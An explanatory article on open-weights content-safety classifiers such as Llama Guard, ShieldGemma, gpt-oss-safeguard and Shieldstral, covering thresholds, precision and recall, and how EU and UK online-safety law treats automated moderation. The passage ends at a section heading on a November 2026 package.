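# Open-Weights Safety Classifiers and Compliance with European Online-Safety Law

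## What is an open-weights safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels or scores content according to whether it breaks a given rule. The content may be a social-media post, an image, or a message to or from a chatbot, and the rule may come from a statute or a platform's terms of service. If a classifier is open-weights, anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) and run it on their own machines, within the terms of a licence. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have all released such models since 2023, and several can run on a single graphics card.

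Four laws affect what a service in the EU or the UK must or may do with such a model. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU regulation on online intermediaries and platforms. Among other things, it sets out what a platform owes a user whose post it removes. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, requires social media and search services to deal with illegal content and protect children. The EU AI Act sets obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models according to their risks and who supplies or uses them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in its own version, governs the processing of personal data, which will often include users' posts.

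Compliance means meeting the duties a law sets and being able to show it, while accountability means having to explain decisions to someone who can check them and force a correction. A platform that publishes an error rate because a law requires it has complied with that duty, but publishing the figure does little to make the platform accountable if nobody outside the company can test it.

### One post through a moderation system

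A hypothetical football forum bans threats of violence. A member uploads a photo of a man in a rival club's scarf, with the caption "He's back on Saturday. Somebody is going to put him in hospital." The post might be a threat, a warning from someone who overheard one, or a crude joke about how much the man drinks.

The forum's software checks the photo first, by converting it into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and comparing that with a database of hashes of known illegal images. Services use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or recompresses a picture, because changing a single pixel changes an exact hash completely. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* on draft amendments to Ofcom's codes of practice refers to perceptual hashes. The amendments follow from Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate images shared without consent, which recommends that certain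 services use hash matching. Ofcom suggests that they use an existing database such as StopNCII.

Hash matching finds copies of known material. The member took this photo last week, so it isn't in any database, and a hash can't show what the caption means. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic content moderation*, distinguish hash matching from predictive machine learning. The forum now needs the predictive kind, so it passes the caption and photo to a safety classifier, which returns a number between 0 and 1, say 0.82.

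That number has no effect until the forum sets a threshold, the score above which it acts. The post comes down if the forum removes everything above 0.8, but stays up for now if the threshold is 0.9. The forum could also use two thresholds. For example, it could remove posts automatically above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human moderator, and take no action below 0.6 unless another user complains. Our post would then go to a moderator. OpenAI similarly advises customers of its hosted moderation service to treat scores as signals for their policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

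### Precision and recall

If the member was passing on a warning and the forum removes the post, the result is a false positive, meaning the system flagged content that does not break the rule. If the member meant the post as a threat and the forum leaves it up, the result is a false negative. The member bears the consequences of a false positive, and the man in the scarf bears those of a false negative.

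Moderation teams count these errors over many posts. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. If the forum receives 10,000 posts in a month and 100 of them contain real threats, moving the threshold might have the following effects. The figures are invented but plausible.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
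|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 120 | 70 |
| Real threats among them | 80 | 60 |
| False positives | 40 | 10 |
| Threats missed (false negatives) | 20 | 40 |
| Precision | 67% | 86% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |

Raising the threshold flags 30 fewer harmless posts but misses 20 more threats. Whether that is better overall depends on factors outside the model: the harm involved, whether a person reviews posts before removal, and how easily users can get posts restored.

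Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading when violations are rare. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate on this forum. Researchers more often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low when either is very low. But F1 can be similar for settings that make very different numbers of wrongful removals. In the table, it is about 0.73 at the lower threshold and 0.71 at the higher one, although the lower threshold produces four times as many wrongful removals.

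Training, like the choice of threshold, can change the balance between precision and recall. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) report how a classifier they built at Mistral changed between training stages. On a validation set of fine-grained harm categories, a version trained only on public safety data reached 91% precision but 46% recall, so most of what it flagged was correct, but it missed more than half of the violations. After they added synthetic examples, recall rose to 95% and precision fell to 76%.

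All these figures are measured against answers assumed to be correct, which are usually the opinions of people who have read the rule. For *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's team sent each example in its dataset to three raters and treated the majority vote as the truth. Three other raters might well have voted the other way on a post like the one about the man in the scarf.

### Where the score comes from

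Most recent safety classifiers are language models that a developer has adapted. A language model works by assigning a number, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A higher logit means a more likely token. Shieldstral exploits this by turning moderation into a question with two possible answers. The platform asks whether the content breaks a rule, and the software looks at only two logits, the one for "yes" and the one for "no". It then computes

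p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the two logits and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the forum's post produces a logit of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 9.04, gives 0.82. That is where the score above came from. A threshold of 0.8 removes the post and a threshold of 0.9 does not.

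The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 1.5 here. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of zero, 0.8 to a gap of about 1.39, and 0.9 to a gap of about 2.20. Calvi and colleagues use a default threshold of 0.5, which flags content when the model assigns "yes" a higher probability than "no", but platforms do not have to keep that default.

A score of 0.82 means an 82% chance that the post breaks the rule only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 82% of all posts scoring around 0.82 really are violations. Mistral calls the score calibrated in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), but the paper's main results are F1 figures at a threshold of 0.5, which cannot establish whether it is. Even a score that was calibrated on test data would lose its calibration on a forum where violations are much rarer than in the test. A platform should probably use the score only to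 rank posts by how suspect they are until it has checked the score against its own posts.

Google's ShieldGemma uses a version of the formula with two adjustable constants. One, the temperature, divides both log likelihoods before the exponential step, and the other pulls every score towards one half. With the settings Google's team used for its published results, the constants have no effect and the formula is the same as Shieldstral's. Changing only the temperature, to 2, would lower the same forum post's score from 0.82 to 0.68.

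### Rules in the weights and rules in the request

A traditional safety classifier learns to apply a policy from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers collect thousands of items that people have labelled under the policy, and the classifier learns to distinguish items that break the policy from those that don't, without seeing the policy. Such a model can be fast, cheap to run and perform well, but when the policy changes, the developers have to gather new labels and train it again.

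Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is the best-known open-weights model with a set list of harms. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) collected 13,997 prompts with chatbot responses to them. Meta's in-house red team, which normally attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, labelled these under six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 language model on three quarters of the data. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the code of the category. Some categories have few examples, so the evidence behind them is thin. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide and self-harm. Later versions have longer lists. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* gives 14 categories for Llama Guard 3, and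 Llama Guard 4, as NVIDIA describes it, covers images as well as text. Both lists come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium.

ShieldGemma, from July 2024, comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google trained it on six harm types, using mostly examples that other language models had written.

People usually call these fixed-category models because the developers have trained particular categories into the weights. But Llama Guard's prompt also lists and describes the categories, and a user can replace them. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to classify content only by the categories in the prompt. They report some success with entirely new policies and no retraining. ShieldGemma depends on its prompt still more, since each request contains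 the text of a single principle and asks whether the content violates it. Calvi and colleagues class ShieldGemma as adaptive and Llama Guard 4 as not, and on their kidnapping examples the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an F1 of 95.5% while Llama Guard 4 scored zero. A user can write any category into either model's prompt, but has less reason to trust the answer when the category differs from those the developers mainly trained the model on.

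A policy-following classifier applies a rule that the platform writes and sends with each item, rather than a fixed list of categories. A change to the rule takes effect with the next request.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview on 29 October 2025, after months of work with ROOST, a non-profit for open safety tools. It comes in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI says the smaller fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and its *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card specifies a single data-centre card for the larger. Each model uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, which makes it cheaper to run. The model takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons in ordinary sentences about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI based it on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it had trained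 by rewarding the model for reaching the same judgments as human experts.

The football forum could give this model its rule on threats, with an added line allowing warnings about other people's threats. The model would then reason in writing about whether the caption is a threat or a warning before deciding. It would not process the photo, because the models handle only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, with higher settings giving deeper reasoning but taking longer. OpenAI intends the reasoning for developers and safety staff and advises against showing it to ordinary users. The reasoning is text that the model generates before answering, and it may be a useful account of the decision without being a complete record of what caused it.

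There is usually no score to set a threshold on. Mozilla.ai's software wrapper for developers leaves the score field empty because, as its page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains, the model gives a verdict and not a calibrated probability. The wrapper also treats any reply it cannot interpret as a failed check. That is a sensible precaution for a chatbot filter, but on a forum that removed posts automatically, a garbled reply from the model would take down somebody's post.

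OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. It also says that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a large platform. For some of its own products, OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier with high recall on all traffic and sends only the content it flags to the slower reasoning model. The reasoning model can correct the fast classifier's false positives but not its false negatives, because it never receives them.

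Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026. With 3 billion parameters, it is far smaller. It handles images and text together and answers in a single step without written reasoning. Each request has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a query that states the rule as a yes-or-no question, and the document to judge. For the forum, the instruction might set a low tolerance for threats, the query might be "Does this post threaten physical violence against a person?", and the document would be the photo with its caption.

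Calvi and colleagues trained one small model to follow rules that were not in its training data, using about 54 million samples, many of them in contrasting pairs. To make these pairs, they had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. The rewritten text appeared twice in the training data, once with a question about the broken rule and the answer "yes", and once with a question about the related rule and the answer "no". A model that had only learned to detect unpleasant content would get the second question wrong.

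This design affects how a platform can later explain a removal. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card recommends one rule per query, so a platform with 20 rules has to run the model 20 times to learn which of them a post breaks. It can instead list all the categories in the instruction and ask whether the content is unsafe, but the answer will not identify the rule. Mistral also trained the model to respond to words such as "strict" and "lenient", so a platform can adjust strictness through the instruction as well as the threshold. To reconstruct a decision months later, it would need to have kept the exact instruction and query as well as the score. Mistral warns that reliability varies between languages and subjects, and that disguised text and very long documents can reduce it.

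The designs compare as follows.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Content | Source of the rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 7 billion | Text | Six trained categories, also listed in the prompt | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes |
| ShieldGemma | July 2024 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Text | Six trained harm types, one principle per prompt | Yes/no score |
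| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | About 20 or 120 billion | Text | The operator's written policy | Reasoning and a verdict |
| Shieldstral | August 2026 | 3 billion | Text and images | The operator's yes-or-no question | Yes/no score |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were built to screen what people ask an AI chatbot and what it replies. Google's team notes that such text differs significantly from what people write to each other on the web. OpenAI and Mistral also list chatbot screening among the main uses of their models. A forum that uses one of these classifiers on ordinary posts is applying it to a different kind of text, so good results on chatbot data may not carry over.

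### What holding the weights allows

Open weights are not quite the same as open source. Open-source software comes with its source code, so a user can rebuild the program. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the training data and training code, which a developer can keep private while releasing the weights. In its help pages, OpenAI answers the question of whether its gpt-oss models are open source by saying that it calls them "open" or "open-weight" and that some of the surrounding tooling may remain proprietary. Being able to download a model also does not guarantee the right to use it. Gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Meta's licence for Llama Guard 3 11B Vision gives no rights to companies based in the EU, according to Microsoft's catalogue page for the model.

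A platform can instead use a classifier through an interface that a vendor runs. It sends each post to the vendor's servers and gets back scores. The essential difference from using open weights is that the vendor, rather than the platform, controls the model. Vendors often charge for this service, though OpenAI's moderation service is free.

A platform with the weights can run the classifier on its own machines, without sending users' posts to another company. OpenAI states that it does not receive the data people put through self-hosted copies of its models. Keeping data in-house matters most for private messages and posts about health, sex or politics.

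The platform can also freeze a version of the classifier. OpenAI tells users of its hosted moderation service that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies relying on its scores may need recalibration. Such upgrades can change results substantially, as happened with Perspective API, a free service for scoring the toxicity of comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog. They cite an experiment in which researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. A forum that had tuned its threshold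 on the older version might have suddenly started removing far fewer comments without changing its rules. Jigsaw has since said in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will close the service on 31 December 2026 and will not help users migrate.

A classifier stored on the forum's own server changes only when the forum changes it, which helps anyone who has to show how the system behaved on a particular day. If the forum freezes its classifier for two years, its decisions will be consistent, but the model will not have been trained on slurs and coded expressions that emerged in that time. Hartmann and colleagues accept that such new language gave Jigsaw good reason to retrain, but they object that it did so silently.

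Having the weights also lets the forum retrain the model. It could collect a few thousand of its own moderators' decisions, including many on football banter, and continue the training on those. A customer of a hosted service can adjust thresholds and ask the vendor for improvements, but usually cannot alter the model.

Finally, the holder can inspect the model, mostly by testing it. Nobody can tell why a caption scored 0.82 by reading the model's three billion numbers, but the holder can change the nationality or religion in a sentence, as many times as they like, and see whether the score changes. A vendor's customers can do some of this too, and early tests of Perspective found that it scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Outsiders could not trace such faults to their source because Jigsaw had left the annotators and the data largely undocumented, and the weights alone would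 not have revealed the source either. Having the weights does let a researcher examine the model's internal workings and repeat someone else's test on exactly the same model years later.

A forum operator who controls the classifier also has to maintain it. OpenAI provides no technical support for self-hosted copies of its models, so if the classifier begins removing harmless posts, the operator has to notice the problem, find the cause and fix it.

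## Does EU law require platforms to filter content automatically?

No EU law requires the football forum to search all its members' posts for illegal content. It could rely on users' reports instead of running a classifier. Some other services have less choice in practice. A video platform with millions of uploads can't meet its copyright duties by hand, and a 2025 judgment requires at least some online marketplaces to examine ads before publishing them.

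### The ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) prohibits any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The EU has had this rule since its e-Commerce Directive of 2000, so most of the case law concerns the older version. The ban limits only what authorities can demand of a platform, so the forum can still choose to run every public post through Shieldstral, subject to data protection law.

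The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the older rule in 2012 to a case about Netlog, a social network. SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and authors, wanted a court to order Netlog to filter uploads for its members' works. The Court of Justice held that EU law prohibited such an order because the filter would have examined every user's files, indefinitely and at Netlog's expense. It also noted that the filter might block lawful files.

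An order to look for specific content is different, and *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18, 2019) shows how far such an order can go. A Facebook user had called the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "lousy traitor", among other insults, and the Austrian courts found the post unlawful. They asked the Court of Justice whether they could order Facebook to remove copies posted by other users, and posts that made the same point in different words.

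The Court held that national courts could order a host to remove identical content, whoever posted it. They could also order it to remove "equivalent" content if the message was essentially unchanged and the post contained details set out in the injunction, such as the name of the person concerned. But the wording could not differ so much that the host would have to assess for itself whether the new post was unlawful. The Court expected hosts to use automated search tools to find this content.

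Suppose a court finds that a post on the forum libelled a referee by alleging a bribe before the cup final. Simple text comparison will find copies of the post. A policy-following classifier could also find paraphrases, if the forum gave it the rule "Does this post allege that the referee took a bribe before the cup final?" But suppose a member writes "Oh sure, the ref was bribed, and the moon landing was filmed in Leeds." This post repeats the allegation to mock people who believe it. The classifier will return an answer, but somebody still has to judge what the post means, and the Court said that an injunction can't require the host to do that.

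The limit will probably not recede as classifiers improve, because the Court was concerned with whether the injunction settles what is unlawful. A host that has to use a classifier to determine this is still making the assessment itself, however accurate the classifier is.

### Liability that begins with knowledge

Even if a platform doesn't have to search for illegal content, what it knows affects its liability. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal content stored by a user as long as it doesn't know about the content and, for damages claims, is also unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the content or block access to it. A user's notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal.

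This rule used to discourage hosts from searching for illegal content. A host that searched was more likely to find some, and lawyers worried that searching might by itself make the host too involved to qualify for protection. Article 7 addresses the lawyers' worry. A host does not lose its protection solely because it searches voluntarily, provided that it does so diligently and in good faith. The DSA's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, add that a host using automated tools should take reasonable steps to make sure they are reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible. A forum that tested its classifier on football banter would therefore have a stronger claim to Article 7's protection than one that never did.

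Article 7 does not let a forum ignore illegal content that its search finds. If a moderator looks at the post about the man in the scarf and concludes that it is a threat, the forum knows about it and has to act. Article 18 also requires a host to tell the police or judicial authorities promptly if it learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

Whether the score alone amounts to knowledge is unsettled. The Court has required knowledge of specific illegal content, so general awareness that some members post threats is not enough. A score of 0.82 concerns a specific post, but it measures the post against the forum's own rule on threats, which may be broader than the criminal law. In the invented figures above, a third of the posts flagged at a threshold of 0.8 were harmless, so it would be odd to say that the forum "knew" all 120 were illegal. But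 if the forum left posts scoring 0.99 unread for a month, a court might well conclude that it was aware of facts that made their illegality apparent. The forum should therefore send its moderators no more posts than they can read promptly.

Article 6 also gives hosts an incentive to remove too much. A forum can be liable for leaving up an illegal post but faces no such risk under that article for removing a lawful one. The DSA's rules on explanations and appeals counter this incentive.

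### Systemic risks and children

The DSA imposes extra duties on very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, harm to children, and harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Possible measures listed in the article include adapting content moderation and testing and adapting algorithms. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

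Neither article explicitly requires a platform to use a classifier. But a service that receives millions of posts a day would find it very hard to show that its measures were effective if it only waited for complaints. The Commission's preliminary findings against the marketplace AliExpress, which it later fined, included failures in proactive moderation. Very large platforms should assume that the regulator expects automated detection. They should also include its mistakes in their risk assessments, because a classifier that removes a lot of lawful speech in one language may itself create a risk under Article 34.

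Article 28 requires any online platform that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, are exempt unless the Commission has designated them as very large platforms. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on Article 28 that cover age checks, accounts that are private by default, recommendations and moderation. They are not binding, but the Commission has said it will use them as a benchmark when it judges compliance. Under the guidelines, a platform's measures depend on the risks of its service, so there is a stronger reason to adopt automated detection on a chat app where adults can message teenagers than on a recipe-sharing site.

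### Terrorist content: one hour to act on an order

The Terrorist Content Regulation, which has applied since June 2022, sets the tightest deadline in this area. A host of any size must remove terrorist content, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving a removal order from a national authority. An authority that has never sent a host an order must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending the first one. Fines for systematic or persistent failure to comply with orders can reach 4% of global turnover.

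A classifier is little help in meeting the deadline itself, because the order identifies the content, usually by its web address, and the host doesn't have to find or judge anything. To respond in time, the host needs a person or a script available at any hour.

Classifiers matter more for the duties that can follow. An authority can decide that a host is "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because it has received two or more final removal orders within 12 months. The host must then take specific measures against such content, but it can choose which ones, such as more staff, better reporting tools for users or technical detection. Under Article 5(8), an authority can't require the host to use automated tools. If the host chooses to use them, it must provide safeguards, particularly human oversight and verification.

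The regulation doesn't treat material as terrorist content if someone shares it for journalism, education, art or research, or to counter terrorism. The same execution video may be propaganda in one post and evidence in another. A model that takes only the video as input will label both posts the same way and get one of them wrong. A model that also takes the caption as input can still make mistakes, because the caption may be false.

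### Copyright: filtering that the law does not name

Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive comes closest to requiring a filter. It covers services such as YouTube, which store large amounts of copyright material uploaded by users and organise and promote it for profit. They are liable for infringing uploads unless they can show that they

- made best efforts to get permission from the rightholder,
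- made best efforts to keep specific works off the service once the rightholder had supplied the necessary information about them, and
- acted quickly on notices and made best efforts to stop the same works coming back.

Services with less than three years in the EU and under €10 million in annual turnover have lighter duties. The football forum is probably outside Article 17, since storing copyright works is not one of its main purposes.

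Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the parts of Article 17 about keeping works off a service. It argued that services could comply only by filtering uploads in advance, which would violate freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, 2022), the Court found that services handling large numbers of uploads would have to check them beforehand with automatic recognition tools. The EU institutions could not name an alternative when the judges asked for one. The Court agreed that such checks restricted freedom of expression, but upheld Article 17 because of its safeguards. Among other things, the measures must not block lawful uploads, and the directive protects quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche.

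The Court added that a filter which might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also applied its reasoning from the Facebook case, holding that a service can't be required to block uploads if it would have to assess independently whether they are unlawful, taking account of the exceptions.

The Court set no minimum precision, but its standard is still demanding because copyright filters mostly work by fingerprinting, and a fingerprint match does not show whether an upload is a parody. Germany's implementing law deals with this partly through fixed limits, which software can apply without recognising parody. The law presumes that some short extracts are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of video or 160 characters of text, if the uploader combines them with other material, uses less than half of the original work and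 meets certain other conditions. These uploads normally stay online during any dispute.

A classifier that takes context into account might do better than a fixed limit, for instance by recognising that a film clip is part of a review. Its safest use would be to allow uploads that a fingerprint match would otherwise block. If the service used the classifier to find infringements that no rightholder had identified, it would go beyond what Article 17 can require, and the classifier's errors would block lawful uploads.

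### Child sexual abuse material: voluntary for now

The rules on child sexual abuse material are still changing. Companies need an exception to the EU's ePrivacy Directive to scan private messages, but not to scan public posts. The directive protects the confidentiality of communications and has covered messaging apps since December 2020.

A 2021 regulation created a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive that let companies scan for child sexual abuse. Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exception lapsed on 3 April, which left companies without a specific EU legal basis for scanning. A new regulation adopted in July restored it until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child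 sexual abuse*. It allows providers to look for abuse material and for grooming, where an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that Parliament voted for that exclusion on 9 July.

Scanning under these rules is voluntary. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that do it.

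The permanent law has been under discussion since May 2022, when the Commission proposed mandatory detection orders. Kiorri (2026) explains in *Why is 'Chat Control' one of the EU's biggest digital rights fights?* that, under the plan, a provider would first assess and reduce the risks on its service. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or independent body for a detection order limited in time and scope. The Council, which represents the member states, left mandatory orders out of the position it agreed in November 2025, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission began that December. The sixth round ended in late September 2026 without agreement on scanning private chats, as Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

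As of 5 December 2026, the Council, the Commission and Parliament had still not reached a deal, and their next round of talks was due on 8 December. The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants to limit searches to individual users and known material, and to require a judge's approval, as Rudl explained in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). At least nine member states want voluntary scanning to cover new material and grooming as well, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

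The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encryption, but the Irish presidency of the Council now proposes to drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules, according to a German Bar Association warning reported by Reuter. Child-protection groups are pressing for a quick agreement. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without one, as O'Keeffe reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (2026). If the talks fail, the temporary rules continue until April 2028.

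The dispute over scope is partly about classifiers. Hash matching is enough to detect known material, but detecting new images and grooming requires a predictive model. Kiorri calls this kind of AI recognition less reliable, and the rarity of grooming makes the problem much worse. Suppose a service carries a billion messages, of which 1,000 involve grooming, and its classifier finds 90% of those while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. These invented numbers favour the classifier, yet it would flag 900 real cases and about a million innocent messages, a precision of less than 0.1%. Human reviewers would have to read about a million private messages, including some between teenagers. A service could reduce the number by looking for patterns across a conversation or by raising the threshold, with some loss of recall.

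A hash match can be accurate even when the case is not a crime, for example for lack of intent. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who has long campaigned against the proposal, told Kiorri that hash scanning produces about 90% of reports but that German figures show more than half of reports are not criminally relevant. That share is therefore not an error rate for hashing. Supporters of scanning reply that every missed image may mean a victim whom nobody finds. CADE cites the Commission's figure that reports of newly created material have risen more than 200-fold in three years, and hash matching can't detect such new material.

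The 2021 regulation allowed companies to scan text in private messages only with technology that could detect patterns pointing to abuse but could not deduce the substance of the messages. An open-weights model like gpt-oss-safeguard would have had difficulty meeting that condition because it writes out its reasoning about what a message means. A company considering such a model for private chats should check whether the 2026 rules contain the same limit.

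### Russmedia: checking ads before publication

The judgment that could most encourage filtering comes from data protection law. In August 2018, somebody used a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia to post an ad that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photos and phone number. Russmedia removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

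Under the hosting rules alone, that prompt removal would normally have protected the company. But in *Russmedia* (C-492/23, December 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the marketplace was itself a controller of the personal data in the ad, meaning it shared responsibility for why and how the data was used. One reason was that Russmedia's terms gave it broad rights to copy, change and pass on ads for its own purposes. According to the Court's press release, *Data protection* (2025), the operator must identify ads that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or sex life, before publishing them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, it must refuse the ad unless another GDPR exception applies.

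A marketplace has to examine every ad to find those with sensitive data. The Court nevertheless held that complying with the GDPR does not amount to general monitoring, and that the liability exemption for hosts does not cover their GDPR duties.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the judgment applies. Wilson Sonsini (2025) reads it as introducing strict monitoring obligations before publication and departing from long-standing case law. A commentary on LexBlog stresses the unusual facts and urges caution in applying the judgment now that the DSA is in force. Woods (2025) also notes doubts about whether it extends to other situations, while Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether small companies and sites with many ads can realistically comply. The ruling concerns ads on a marketplace, which differ from ordinary forum posts. But many social platforms also give themselves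 broad rights over what users post, so they can't safely assume that the reasoning applies only to marketplaces.

A classifier can do only part of what the Court asked for. Shieldstral could judge from the text and photo whether an ad reveals information about someone's sex life. The ad in the Russmedia case would probably have scored high, but so would a lawful ad by a person offering the same services, since the two might be identical word for word. They differ in who posted them and whether the person shown agreed, which can't be determined from the ads themselves. The marketplace would need to check the advertiser's identity for every flagged ad, including harmless ads flagged by mistake.

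### Where automation is required

None of these laws expressly requires a platform to use a classifier. In the table, "expected in practice" means that the law doesn't specify a tool, but a service handling large amounts of content would struggle to comply without one.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty | Automated detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Articles 6 to 8 | All hosts | Act quickly on known illegal content | Optional |
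| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Expected in practice |
| DSA Article 28 | Platforms open to minors, except most small companies | Keep minors safe | Optional for low-risk services; expected in practice for large, high-risk ones |
| Injunctions under *Glawischnig-Piesczek* | Hosts that receive one | Remove identical and equivalent posts | Expected in practice, for near copies |
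| Terrorist Content Regulation, removal orders | All hosts that make users' content public | Remove within one hour | Optional |
| Terrorist Content Regulation, specific measures | Hosts an authority finds "exposed" | Reduce terrorist content | Optional; authorities can't require it |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17 | Large content-sharing services | Keep identified works off the service | Expected in practice |
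| Temporary child-abuse rules, to April 2028 | Messaging services without end-to-end encryption | None to scan; safeguards apply if they do | Optional |
| Proposed child-abuse regulation | Still under negotiation | Still under negotiation | Undecided |
| GDPR after *Russmedia* | Marketplaces, perhaps other platforms | Identify ads with sensitive data before publication | Expected in practice |

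## What does the UK's Online Safety Act ask of detection technology?

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's ban on general monitoring. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, argues that the Online Safety Act's preventative duties envisage obligations that the DSA rules out. The Act uses the term "proactive technology" for tools that look for harmful content without needing a report, and Ofcom has recommended more of it since its first code in December 2024.

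The duties apply to services where users can come across other users' posts, including the football forum, which must take proportionate steps to protect its members from illegal content. As Ofcom (2026) explains in its annual report on technology notices, a provider should judge content illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the content amounts to an offence, using all the relevant information reasonably available to it. This standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, but applying it can require information that a classifier isn't given. Shieldstral scored the post about the man in the scarf 0.82 from the photo and caption alone, but the rest of the thread might show that everyone was joking about his drinking.

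### Recommended measures and other routes

The Act leaves the details to Ofcom, which publishes codes of practice that list recommended measures and the services each one is for. The *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), explains that a provider that follows every relevant measure in a code is treated in law as having met the corresponding duty. A provider can use other measures, but it must keep a record of them, explain how they meet the duty and be able to show that they are as effective. Departing from a code does not by itself make a provider liable, though a court must take the code into account where it is relevant.

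The codes are formally voluntary, but providers have a strong reason to follow them. If Ofcom recommends hash matching for a service and the service wants to use a classifier instead, it would need evidence that the classifier protects users as well as hash matching would. For an open-weights classifier, a useful record would contain the exact model version, the rule it applied, the threshold, and the results of tests on the service's own posts. An operator that has frozen its model can rerun those tests when Ofcom asks about them. Ofcom requested and received 104 risk assessments in 2025, according to its implementation timetable, which it keeps up to date (Ofcom, 2023).

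### The package of November 2026

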